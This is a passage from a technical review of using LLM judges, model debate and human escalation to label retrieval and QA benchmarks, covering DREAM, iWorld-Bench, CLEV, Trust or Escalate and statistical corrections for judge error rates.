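Llama tends to accept passages, while Qwen2.5-72B tends to reject them. Mixed pairs accept relevant passages at a rate between the two, but they disagree more often and so need more human review. Ban and colleagues conclude that a mixed debate is worthwhile only if all the models are strong.

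The DREAM paper also concludes that four debaters are worse than two, because their balanced accuracy is lower. But four copies of Llama wrongly accept only 2.8% of irrelevant passages, compared with 8.1% for two copies, so the comparison depends on how many passages are irrelevant. If each setup's error rates applied to all 700 test passages, four debaters would make about 32 errors and two would make about 43. The gap would grow with a larger share of irrelevant passages, although four debaters send three times as many cases to people.

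The researchers compared all these versions on the same 700 passages and reported the one with the highest balanced accuracy, so its score on new passages might be slightly lower.

### Labelling 116,622 passages

Ban and colleagues then used DREAM to fill gaps in the seven collections, and named the result BRIDGE. For each of 3,657 questions, they gathered the top ten passages from 25 retrieval systems, which search a collection for passages relevant to a question. This gave 296,053 question-passage pairs, of which 116,622 remained after filtering.

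The debaters agreed on about 104,400 passages in the first round and another 8,100 in the second. The remaining 4,056, or 3.5%, went to crowd workers. This share ranged from 1.3% for the Wikipedia questions, whose answers average only two words, to 4.4% for the science questions.

Human review cost about $506, or 12 cents per escalated passage. At the paper's estimate of $0.00047 per debate, running the models would add about $55, not counting the filter. The paper describes DREAM as 200 times cheaper than crowd labelling, which costs 10 cents per passage, but this comparison leaves out human review. With review included, DREAM costs about half a cent per passage, making it about 20 times cheaper than crowd labelling.

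DREAM marked 29,824 passages as newly relevant, more than four times the 6,976 that the original benchmarks had listed. On average, these made up 17% of a retrieval system's top ten. The share ranged from 6.5% for one older system to 22.3% for one that uses a language model to expand the question before searching. The original benchmarks had therefore penalised some systems much more than others.

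With the new labels, 20 of the 25 retrieval systems changed rank. All of them scored higher on Hit@10, the share of questions with at least one relevant passage in the top ten. BM25, a standard keyword method, rose from 0.42 to 0.65, and the best system, Arctic, rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

### How many of the new labels are wrong

DREAM wrongly accepted 8.1% of the irrelevant passages in the test. That is a low rate, but the full run contained so many irrelevant passages that it could produce thousands of false labels. The number can be estimated by assuming that DREAM made errors at the same rates in the full run as in the test. If *R* of the 116,622 passages are really relevant, then:

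0.984*R* + 0.081(116,622 − *R*) = 29,824

This gives an *R* of about 22,600. DREAM would have accepted about 22,200 of these, so the other 7,600 new labels, a quarter of the total, would be wrong. At the same error rates, only about 16% of the passages accepted in the test were irrelevant. The share is higher in the full run because only an estimated 19% of its passages were relevant, compared with 30% in the test.

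The estimate is sensitive to the false acceptance rate, which comes from only 488 irrelevant passages. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 5.7% to 10.5%, which corresponds to between 5,200 and 10,100 false labels.

Another result in the paper suggests a higher rate. In the experiment that swapped the starting positions, the debaters in their usual order agreed that 269 passages were relevant. The experts had marked only 212 of the 700 passages as relevant, so at least 57 of the 269 must have been wrong, which is about 12% of the irrelevant passages. At that rate, about 11,800 of the new labels, or 40%, would be wrong. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which might come from a separate run of the debate.

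The error rates may also differ between the test and the full run because the test had the same number of passages from each collection, while the full run had almost twice as many from the technology forums as from the recreation forums. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, as in the medical study by Cecil and Freedman.

Some indirect evidence suggests that many of the new labels are right. Ban and colleagues had a language model answer the questions using the retrieved passages. Retrieval and the final answer either both succeeded or both failed 84% of the time with the new labels, up from 70% with the original ones. But marking passages as relevant too freely could also raise this share, because more of the questions that the model answered correctly would then count as retrieval successes.

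False labels could distort the ranking of retrieval systems, because they may help systems that are good at finding passages that merely look relevant more than they help others. Hit@10 is also easy to inflate, since one false label among ten passages can turn a failure into a success. The researchers didn't check the new ranking against one based on expert labels. Checking the labels directly would take fairly little work. If experts read 400 of the 29,824 new passages, chosen at random, they could estimate the share of wrong labels to within about four percentage points.

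### Does reading the debate help reviewers or sway them?

On escalated passages, the crowd workers' balanced accuracy was 92.0% when they saw the debate and 87.3% when they didn't. They accepted more of the relevant passages and rejected more of the irrelevant ones, so the debate didn't just push them towards one verdict. Because only 3.5% of passages are escalated, this raises DREAM's overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The overall gain would be larger in a system that escalates more passages.

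The workers also agreed more (Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 instead of 0.50). Higher agreement is weak evidence that the debate helped, because three people who read the same misleading argument may all make the same mistake.

The accuracy figures have a related problem, because the experts who set the reference labels had also read arguments for and against each passage, written by a smaller Llama model. If these arguments swayed the experts, workers who read Llama's arguments would match the experts' labels more often without being more accurate. DREAM's own score could be too high for the same reason.

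In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that those who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them. When the researchers evaluated a model against these labels, its F1 score on some labels was up to 0.56 higher than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. But those annotators saw only the model's suggestions, while DREAM's reviewers and experts saw arguments for both sides.

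Showing people arguments for both sides seems safer than giving them advice from one side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two copies of the model argued opposite sides, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% when a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, 13% of initially correct answers still became wrong after the debate, compared with 36% after advice from a single copy.

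Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with 507 people and debates between copies of the newer Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but didn't improve after advice from one side. In an older study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people were about as accurate with an AI debate (78%) as with a single AI adviser (80%). The study attributes this partly to the AI debaters being poor at finding useful evidence.

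Reviewers may do even better when they see only the evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had a model check 1,918 AI-generated sentences for factual errors, and sent people the 280 it was least confident about. People judged 71.3% of those correctly, compared with 60.5% for the model. Using human verdicts for these sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

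The researchers then tried ten ways of helping the reviewers. Showing them the model's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely too much on the model. Showing only search results and quotations avoided this and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. However, the benefit disappeared as reviewers gained experience, and some other kinds of help began to make them less accurate.

DREAM's reviewers see both debaters' reasoning and the sentences they quote. Because the debaters disagree, a reviewer has no single verdict to copy, but one debater may still persuade the reviewer of a wrong answer. Ban and colleagues compared the full debate only with no debate. To test whether the arguments mislead reviewers, they could show some reviewers just the quoted sentences and compare all the reviewers' labels with those of experts who hadn't read any model's arguments.

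## iWorld-Bench and CLEV: what to do with a split vote

When judges disagree, an evaluator can ask a person or another model to decide. People cost more, but another model may share the judges' mistakes. The benchmark iWorld-Bench used people, while the scoring method CLEV uses a model. They also differ in how they treat items that every judge rejects, which matters when an answer key is incomplete.

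### Three votes, then people

Fang, Lei and colleagues (2026) built *iWorld-Bench*, a test for world models, which generate video that responds to a user's actions. They collected 330,000 video clips and had GPT-4o label each with the type of place, a short description, the weather or lighting, and a list of visible objects. Three other models (Gemini 3.0 Flash, Qwen-VL-Max and Kimi-K2.5) then looked at frames from each clip and voted on whether the label was accurate overall.

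| "Yes" votes | Share of clips | Approximate number | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 81.4% | 268,620 | Accepted, with a spot check |
| Two | 15.1% | 49,830 | Human review |
| One | 2.9% | 9,570 | Human review |
| None | 0.5% | 1,650 | Human review |

People therefore reviewed every clip without three "yes" votes, including those that all three models rejected. This came to 61,380 clips, or 18.6%. (The rows add up to slightly less because of rounding.)

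The models' votes cost about $2,800, less than a cent per clip. Ten volunteers spent about 1,200 hours on 71,380 clips, including the spot check, about a minute per clip. At that pace, checking all 330,000 clips would have taken about 5,500 hours.

The volunteers changed only 6.35% of the flagged labels, about 3,900, so each correction took about 16 reviews. They often kept labels that most of the models had rejected. About 11,200 clips had one "yes" vote or none, and even if all the corrections were among these clips, the volunteers left at least 7,300 of their labels unchanged. However, the volunteers could see GPT-4o's label and the models' votes, so they may have kept some labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

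The clips with two "yes" votes took up roughly 840 of the 1,200 hours. Fang and colleagues didn't accept these automatically because such splits often involved ambiguous weather or missing objects. But they don't report how many corrections came from this group, so it isn't clear whether the extra hours were worthwhile.

### What the spot check shows

The volunteers also checked 10,000 of the 268,620 accepted clips, and all of them passed. The paper gives no other error rate for the accepted labels. This result would be strong evidence that the labels are accurate if the clips were chosen at random and the reviewers could recognise a wrong label.

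The result is surprisingly good, given that Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts. The clips may have been much easier. Reviewers may also have passed labels with small errors, because they were asked whether each label was accurate overall. The researchers could have tested this by adding some deliberately wrong labels to the sample and counting how many the reviewers caught.

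The rule of accepting an item automatically only if every judge accepts it also applies to judging answers, but the percentages don't, because they come from checking labels on video clips. The models could see the evidence in the frames, while a judge deciding whether "Jicheng" is a former name of Beijing has to know it or look it up. Nearly all the labels also seem to have been right from the start, which is rarely true of answers to difficult questions.

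### Two judges and a tie-breaker

*CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025) uses two judges and adds a third only when they disagree. The method first appeared in March 2025 under another name, in *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025). In that version, the first two judges were Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Mistral 7B, and GPT-3.5 broke ties. Each judge received the question, the reference answers and the reply, and gave a true-or-false verdict with a short explanation.

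The researchers took 300 questions from each of five datasets and had five models answer them, which gave 7,500 replies. Three graduate students labelled the replies, and their majority label served as the standard. The third judge had to settle 1,318 cases, or 17.6%.

| Dataset | Third judge needed | Average macro F1 | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 8.0% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
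| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 12.7% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 14.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 16.9% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| FreshQA (including recent events) | 36.2% | 0.91 | not given |

The agreement figures are averages over four of the five models that answered the questions. They leave out DeepSeek-V3, which gave the most correct answers and was harder to score on AmbigQA. The judges split on 25.7% of its AmbigQA replies, and the final kappa was 0.77. The students accepted 84.3% of all its replies on this dataset, Llama 73.7% and Mistral 93.3%, so Llama was too strict and Mistral too lenient. Badshah and Sajjad found no clear reason why its replies caused more disagreement.

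The paper reports over 90% fewer calls to the third judge and savings of up to 95% of the cost, but its totals show an 82% reduction in those calls. The first two judges still evaluate every reply, so the total number of calls fell from 22,500 to 16,318, or 27%. The saving can't exceed a third of the calls, although it could be a larger share of the cost if the third judge is expensive. Here the third judge's calls cost an estimated $0.59, and using it on every reply would have cost about $3.40.

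CLEV should be as accurate as a full vote by the same three judges, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. But the paper reports differences, the largest on Mixtral's answers to TriviaQA, where macro F1 was 0.88 with CLEV and 0.95 with the full vote. It attributes them to rare cases in which all the judges are wrong, but those cases would affect both methods equally, so the two results must come from different sets of verdicts or labels.

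### How good is the tie-breaker?

A rough estimate from the published kappas, which cover four datasets and four models, is that about 130 of the 4,800 final verdicts differed from the students' majority label. The judges had split on 587 of the 4,800. Even if every error came from a split, GPT-3.5 would have been right on at least three quarters of the splits.

The model that settled unresolved debates in the DREAM study did much worse, and was right only about half the time. GPT-3.5 had the reference answer to compare with each reply, and it was a different model from the two judges. DREAM's debaters had also already exchanged arguments, so the cases they left unresolved were probably harder.

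Some splits reflect noise rather than a hard case. When GPT-3.5 had to explain its verdicts on 100 replies, they were the same in all five runs. When it gave only a verdict, 13% of its verdicts changed between runs. Asking for an explanation could therefore reduce the number of splits to settle.

### The two rules on 10,000 answers

In CLEV, Llama accepted 64.8% of replies, Mistral accepted 69.2%, and the two split on 17.6%. Adding the two acceptance rates double-counts the replies both accepted and counts each split once, so both accepted (64.8 + 69.2 − 17.6)/2 = 58.2%. Both rejected the remaining 24.2%.

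The table shows how much human time 10,000 answers would take at these rates and at those from iWorld-Bench. It gives the time at one minute per review, which was the volunteers' pace, and at five minutes, which may be more realistic if a reviewer has to look something up.

| Rule | Model calls | Human reviews | Hours at 1 minute | Hours at 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWorld-Bench: people review anything without three acceptances | 30,000 | 1,860 | 31 | 155 |
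| CLEV: a third model settles splits | 21,757 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLEV's two judges, with people settling splits | 20,000 | 1,757 | 29 | 146 |
| CLEV's two judges, with people reviewing splits and joint rejections | 20,000 | 4,180 | 70 | 348 |

The first row understates the human workload of using iWorld-Bench's rule to score answers, because its models unanimously rejected only 0.5% of the clips. The last row gives a better idea. Adding a third judge could only increase the number of reviews, since an answer would then need three acceptances to avoid review.

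Having a third model judge only the 1,757 splits would cost less than a dollar at GPT-3.5's price. Crowd workers would cost about $210 at the 12 cents per case that DREAM paid, and specialists would cost far more. If the third model were wrong on a quarter of the splits, reviewers who are always right would correct about 440 verdicts. Human review seems worth paying for if individual verdicts matter, but a model tie-breaker may be good enough for a rough comparison of two models.

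Split rates can also be much higher. In CLEV's test they ranged from 4.7% for Mixtral's answers to HotpotQA to 44.3% for GPT-3.5's answers to FreshQA. In *Frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of real-world fact checks*, five leading models sorted claims into four categories and were unanimous on only a third of them. Reviewing every split would take 6,700 reviews per 10,000 claims, while reviewing only the 13% of claims where no category had a majority would take 1,300. Some of the other splits are only between neighbouring categories, such as "true" and "mostly true", and a valid-or-invalid verdict would remove part of that disagreement.

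### Errors that neither rule catches

Neither rule catches a wrong answer that every judge accepts, unless a spot check happens to include it. One reply in CLEV's test gave January 1, 2023 as the date of the last American football game between the Patriots and the Dolphins. The reference answer was November 24, 2024, but one judge accepted the reply, wrongly stating that it matched the reference. If the other judge had also accepted it, CLEV would not have sent it to the third.

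Two judges will miss more of these errors than three. In the earlier example of judges who are each right 90% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.391, two judges are both wrong on 4.5% of items and three are all wrong on 2.7%. CLEV doesn't call the third judge when the first two agree, so any dissent from that judge is lost. This doesn't change the majority vote, but it matters if a single dissent would send the answer to a person.

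The problem is much worse without reference answers. In another test, Badshah and Sajjad removed them and had the judges score GPT-3.5's answers to HotpotQA. Llama accepted 85.3% of the answers and Mistral 86.3%, so at least 71.6% must have been accepted by both. The students, who had the references, accepted only 54.0%. At least 17.6% of the answers were therefore accepted by both judges but rejected by the students. Bringing in a third judge or a person only for split votes wouldn't correct any of these errors.

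### Why unanimous rejections may need review

Some false rejections do split the vote. In one case, the reply and the reference both named Hermann Müller as the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles. Mistral rejected the reply, with the explanation that Müller had been chancellor and Gustav Stresemann had signed the treaty. A judge that compared the reply with the reference would probably have accepted it, and the tie-breaker could then have corrected Mistral's mistake.

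When the answer key lacks a valid answer, the vote usually doesn't split, because all the judges work from the same key. If "Jicheng" is missing, CLEV records a confident rejection, while iWorld-Bench's rule would send the answer to a person. CLEV's close agreement with human labels is little help in estimating how often this happens, because the students were also told to base their decisions mainly on the reference answer.

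Joint rejections are also common on questions that may have several valid answers. On AmbigQA, both judges rejected about 28% of the replies, and they split on 13%. Reviewing all the joint rejections would take about twice as much work as reviewing the splits, and most of the rejections are probably justified.

An evaluator could reduce the work by grouping rejected replies that give the same answer to the same question, so a reviewer checks each answer only once. It also makes sense to check a random sample of rejections first, to see whether valid answers are common enough to justify reviewing the rest, and to begin that review with questions likely to have several valid answers.

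If the judges have no key, reviewers should probably reverse the priority. The judges' main fault in the HotpotQA test was accepting too many answers, so reviewers would find more errors among the answers that both judges accepted. In either case, reviewers should judge the answer itself, not just whether it matches the key, before they see the models' votes.

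## Trust or Escalate: setting the escalation threshold from human labels

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets an evaluator choose an error rate in advance, which a rule such as escalating every split vote does not. The evaluator decides how often automatic verdicts must agree with people, then uses a set of human labels to find how confident a judge must be to reach that level. If a judge's confidence is below this threshold, the item goes to a stronger judge. If no judge is confident enough, the item gets no automatic verdict. LARA also learns from human labels, but it starts from a fixed budget and has no target error rate.

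The judges in this study compare two replies to a prompt and pick the better one. The same procedure works for valid-or-invalid verdicts.

### Confidence from simulated annotators

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability a judge gives to its own verdict, but judges tend to be overconfident. Jung and colleagues instead have the judge imitate several annotators. They typically prompt it five times, each time with up to five examples of one annotator's past choices, and average the probabilities:

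Confidence = the largest value, over the possible verdicts *y*, of (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*y* | item, examples from annotator *j*)

Suppose the five runs give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 that reply A is better. The average is 0.70, so the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.70.

On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot replies, this method cut GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with people) from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Most of the improvement doesn't seem to come from imitating real people, because replacing the annotators' choices in the examples with random ones still gave a calibration error of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705.

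### Finding the threshold

The method guarantees that, for a new item:

*P*(the judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here λ is the confidence threshold and α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky calibration set, the set of human-labelled items used to choose the threshold. The main tests used 500 such items and a δ of 0.1. The procedure has four steps:

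1. Run the judge on the calibration set and record each verdict and its confidence.
2. Start with a very high threshold. Count the items that reach it, and how many of their verdicts disagree with the human label.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still occur with probability at least δ.
4. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first threshold that fails and keep the last one that passed.

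Suppose α and δ are both 0.1. At a threshold of 0.95, 100 items qualify and 5 verdicts disagree with people. The upper bound is 9.1%, so the threshold passes. At the next threshold, 0.90, 200 items qualify and 15 verdicts disagree. The observed rate is 7.5%, but the bound is 10.5%, so the threshold stays at 0.95.

Jung and colleagues also tested a threshold without this margin for bad luck. With GPT-4-turbo judging summaries from the TL;DR dataset, they chose the lowest threshold at which the observed disagreement was under 10%. It met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

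The calculation also shows that stricter targets need more human labels. Even if a judge never disagrees with people, it takes 22 accepted items to establish a 10% limit on disagreement and 230 to establish a 1% limit.

When there are several judges, each has its own threshold, calibrated only on the items that earlier judges weren't confident about. "Trust or Escalate" divides δ by the number of judges, so the chance that any threshold is too low stays below δ. If every judge stays within the limit on the items it accepts, the whole cascade does too.

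### Agreement and coverage

The researchers tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on three datasets.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Runs that met the target | Coverage | Accepted verdicts from GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 90.8% | 55.7% | 43.5% |
| ChatArena | 85% | 91.0% | 63.2% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 90.2% | 42.6% | 28.9% |

The method met its targets in slightly more than the guaranteed 90% of runs, while GPT-4-turbo without a threshold never met them. But between 37% and 57% of the items got no verdict, so an evaluator who needs a label for every item would still have many to review. If reviewers labeled the remaining TL;DR items without mistakes, a 10% disagreement rate among the accepted verdicts would leave an error rate of 5.6% across all the items.

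Newer judges would probably cover more items at the same targets. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the judge is, because a bad judge gets a higher threshold.

Human labels can also show which judges are worth using. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a labelled sample to drop redundant judges and to call others only for certain kinds of item. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can identify the reply that better follows instructions, the resulting plan used an average of 3.5 judges per item and was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the full panel of seven and 68.2% for the best single judge. On a set of ordinary chatbot comparisons, the plan used one judge because adding more didn't help.

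### Choosing among many replies

Confidence may be less useful when a judge has to choose among many replies, because the judge must divide its probability among more options, much as the models in MACE did among several correct answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, had judges pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 replies. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the share of runs that met the target fell from 82% with five replies to 50% with 20. Their method first narrows the replies to a shortlist that very probably contains the one people preferred, then applies a threshold to the judge's choice from that shortlist. With this method, at least 91% of runs met the target.

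These results need some caution. If confidence ranks items badly, the four-step test's guarantee should still hold, but coverage should fall. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. For GPT-OSS-120B on TL;DR, a single threshold reportedly gave average agreement of 85%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. Those figures can't be right if, as the paper also reports, nearly a quarter of the runs fell below the 81% target.

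The shortlist method assumes that exactly one reply is best, which often isn't true of multi-answer questions. Judging each reply separately as valid or invalid avoids this assumption and leaves the judge only two options, however many answers are correct.

### When calibration items and new items differ

The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration set. To see what happens when they don't, Jung and colleagues calibrated on replies from some ChatArena models and tested on replies from others. The cascade still met the 85% target in 91.0% of runs, although coverage fell to 55.4%. This is encouraging for evaluators who want to score a new model, but both sets contained the same kind of questions.

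A change in the share of multi-answer questions could matter more. Suppose the accepted verdicts are wrong on 4% of single-answer questions and 30% of multi-answer questions. If a fifth of the accepted items are multi-answer, the overall error rate is 9.2%, which meets a 10% limit. If half of the accepted items on a new benchmark are multi-answer, the rate is 17%.

Even on the original mixture, nearly a third of the accepted verdicts on multi-answer questions are wrong, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the average. An evaluator who cares about these questions should give them their own calibration set and threshold.

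### When the human label is the wrong target

The method also treats the human label as correct. This is reasonable when the aim is to predict what people prefer, but a preferred reply can be invalid. In one published example, the query is "Who is Nicola Tesla?" and one reply is "A great electrical engineer". The annotators unanimously preferred a longer reply that wrongly refers to Tesla as "she". Mistral-7B also chose the longer reply, so the method counts this as a success.

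If annotators follow an answer key that lacks "Jicheng", a judge is marked wrong for accepting that answer, and confident rejections of it help to justify a lower threshold. More calibration items can't fix this if the annotators label them from the same key.

People disagree on some items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tests judges on descriptions of computer code, finds that combining several people's ratings into one label often makes judges appear to match or surpass people on such items. In the ChatArena test, an average of 90.2% of annotators chose the majority label on items the cascade accepted, compared with 81.5% on those it left undecided. The threshold therefore picks out harder items, but reviewers will also be less reliable on them.

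### Thresholds for factual answers

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies a similar method to short factual answers. The judge sees no reference answer. If its confidence is below a threshold, it searches the web and tries again with the top three results and a second threshold. Items that fail both are marked for human review, although the researchers didn't carry out that review.

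The table shows coverage when Qwen3-14B judged answers from Llama-3.1-70B, for three limits on the error rate.

| Questions | 10% limit | 15% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 46% | 85% | 100% |
| PopQA | 4% | 31% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 7% | 31% | 53% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 23% | 51% |

Web search increased coverage a lot. Without it, coverage on Natural Questions at the 20% error limit would have been 12%. But a 20% error rate is too high for most benchmarks, and with a 10% limit, people would have to review nearly everything outside TriviaQA. The judges are small models, and stronger ones should do better.

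The labels may cause part of the difficulty. A small Qwen model labeled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference, so a judge that rightly accepted an answer missing from the reference was marked wrong. Badshah and colleagues suggest that coverage was lower for Llama-3.1-70B than for a smaller model partly because the larger model's answers were more diverse, which would fit this explanation.

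The proof also covers only a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the main method searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. "Trust or Escalate" describes a stricter version that corrects for the search. In the main tests, the average error rates stayed at or below the limits.

### Checking the verdicts nobody escalated

An evaluator can test whether a threshold works by having people check a random sample of the accepted verdicts. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* verdicts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%. For 300 verdicts:

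*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

A quick approximation is 3/*n*. The bound rises quickly if the reviewers find errors:

| Errors found in 300 verdicts | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

With two errors, the sample would have to be about 630 to keep the bound at 1%. The spot check in iWorld-Bench found no errors in 10,000 labels. By the same calculation, the bound there is 0.03%, or about 80 of the 268,620 accepted labels, if the sample was random and the reviewers missed nothing.

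Published checks of judges are often too small to establish such low rates. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a judge that decides whether an AI agent declined to act disagreed with the human majority on 4 of 200 items, so its true disagreement rate could be as high as 4.5%. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, the judge was wrong on 22 of 300 items, so its true error rate could be as high as 10.3%.

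A random audit works even if the judges on a panel make the same mistakes. At the 9.1% error rate of the unanimous verdicts in Kohli's study, a random sample of 300 verdicts would contain about 27 errors. To bound the error rate on multi-answer questions, the evaluator has to sample enough of those questions. If only 60 of the 300 verdicts concern multi-answer questions and none of the 60 is wrong, the upper bound on their error rate is 4.9%. A 1% bound would require 300 verdicts on multi-answer questions with no errors. Sampling one reply per question is also better, because a gap in the answer key can produce the same error in many replies.

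Reviewers' mistakes also limit how low an error rate their labels can establish. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software design, two human reviewers disagreed on 10.4% of the criteria they judged. Labels from one such reviewer couldn't establish that a judge is wrong only 1% of the time. If reviewers notice only half of the wrong verdicts, finding none in 300 gives an upper bound of about 2% on the judge's error rate.

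The evaluator should also choose the sample size before starting, because adding items until the bound falls below 1% may mean stopping on a chance run of favorable results. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops an estimation method that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops. In tests with about 500 to 1,500 human labels, it remained valid when the correlation between judges' errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82, because its validity depends on random audits rather than the judges' accuracy.

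### Correcting a benchmark score

The human labels from an audit can also correct a model's overall score, provided that the sample covers all of its answers and not just the accepted verdicts. One method, prediction-powered inference, measures how far the judge's pass rate is from the human one on the sample and adjusts the full score by the difference:

Corrected score = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the sample

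Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On a random sample of another 300 answers, it passes 81% and people pass 74%. The corrected score is 80 + (74 − 81) = 73%.

The formula from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* is unstable when the judge is very lenient. Prediction-powered inference avoids this instability, but it needs human labels for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the first formula can reuse one set of labels for several models if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

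### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much a judge can help with this kind of estimate. If people label a random sample and the correction is unbiased, then for the same precision:

Labels needed with the judge ≥ (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The limit holds no matter how many verdicts the judge produces. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

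The reason is that a good model makes few errors, and a judge that is wrong just as often makes them hard to count. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 answers and the judge agrees with people on 90 of 100. The judge's value depends on which ten verdicts it gets wrong:

| The judge's ten errors | ρ² | Human labels needed, instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects ten valid answers | 0.44 | 556 |
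| Rejects five valid answers and accepts five invalid ones | 0.20 | 802 |
| Accepts all ten invalid answers | 0 | 1,000 |

All three judges have 90% agreement, but the last one accepts everything and saves no labels.

In tests on two benchmarks, the possible saving was nearly always less than half, even when the judge was better than the tested model. Most exceptions came from leading models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

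A judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more when judging is much easier than answering, for example because the judge has a complete answer key. In MSQA, the judge agreed with people on 98% of replies from models that were right about 55% of the time. If its errors were evenly split between accepting wrong replies and rejecting right ones, ρ² would be about 0.92, enough to cut the human labels needed by a factor of 12. The reduction would be smaller with an incomplete key.

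Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same relationship into a way to plan a study. To match the precision of *n*\* human labels, an evaluator with judge verdicts on *N* items needs this many human reviews:

*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1)/(1 − ρ²))

With 2,000 judge verdicts and a ρ² of 0.70, 65 human reviews are enough to match the precision of 200 human labels. With a ρ² of 0.50, the limit in Dorner and colleagues' result, the formula gives 105 reviews. More verdicts would reduce these numbers only slightly, because the number of reviews can't fall below (1 − ρ²)*n*\*, which is 60 in the first case and 100 in the second.

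Kim also shows that people should review more items of the kinds the judge handles badly. In an example with two groups of 500 items, one with a ρ² of 0.8 and the other with a ρ² of 0.3, the best plan is to review 33 items from the first and 61 from the second. Multi-answer questions would usually belong in the second group. The evaluator needs a pilot study to estimate ρ², and overestimating it would lead to too few reviews.

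### Results with the models of 2026

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared how many human labels were needed to measure a model's accuracy directly and how many were needed to correct a judge's verdicts. Using a judge required fewer labels in only 6 of 56 pairs of judge and tested model on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

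Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts about GPT-5.5 were right 84% of the time, but correcting for its errors would have taken four times as many human labels as measuring GPT-5.5's accuracy directly. The best result came when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which took about 31% fewer labels than direct measurement.

These results are worse than they have to be under the limit from Dorner and colleagues, partly because Choi and colleagues used the correction that divides by the judge's ability to separate right from wrong answers. Prediction-powered inference can give a poor judge little or no weight, so if there are enough labels to set that weight, using the judge shouldn't increase the number of labels needed.

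Choi and colleagues also tried using human labels without a judge. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Confidence may separate right from wrong answers less well on multi-answer questions, but the estimate would still be unbiased, because this depends only on random sampling within each group.

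Escalated items also have to count towards the final score. Dorner and colleagues warn that leaving them out can bias a comparison of models. Suppose 70% of a model's answers get an automatic verdict, and the model is right on 90% of those and half of the rest. Its true score is 78%, but the automatic verdicts alone would give 90%. If people can't review all the escalated answers, they can review a random sample and estimate the score for that group from it.
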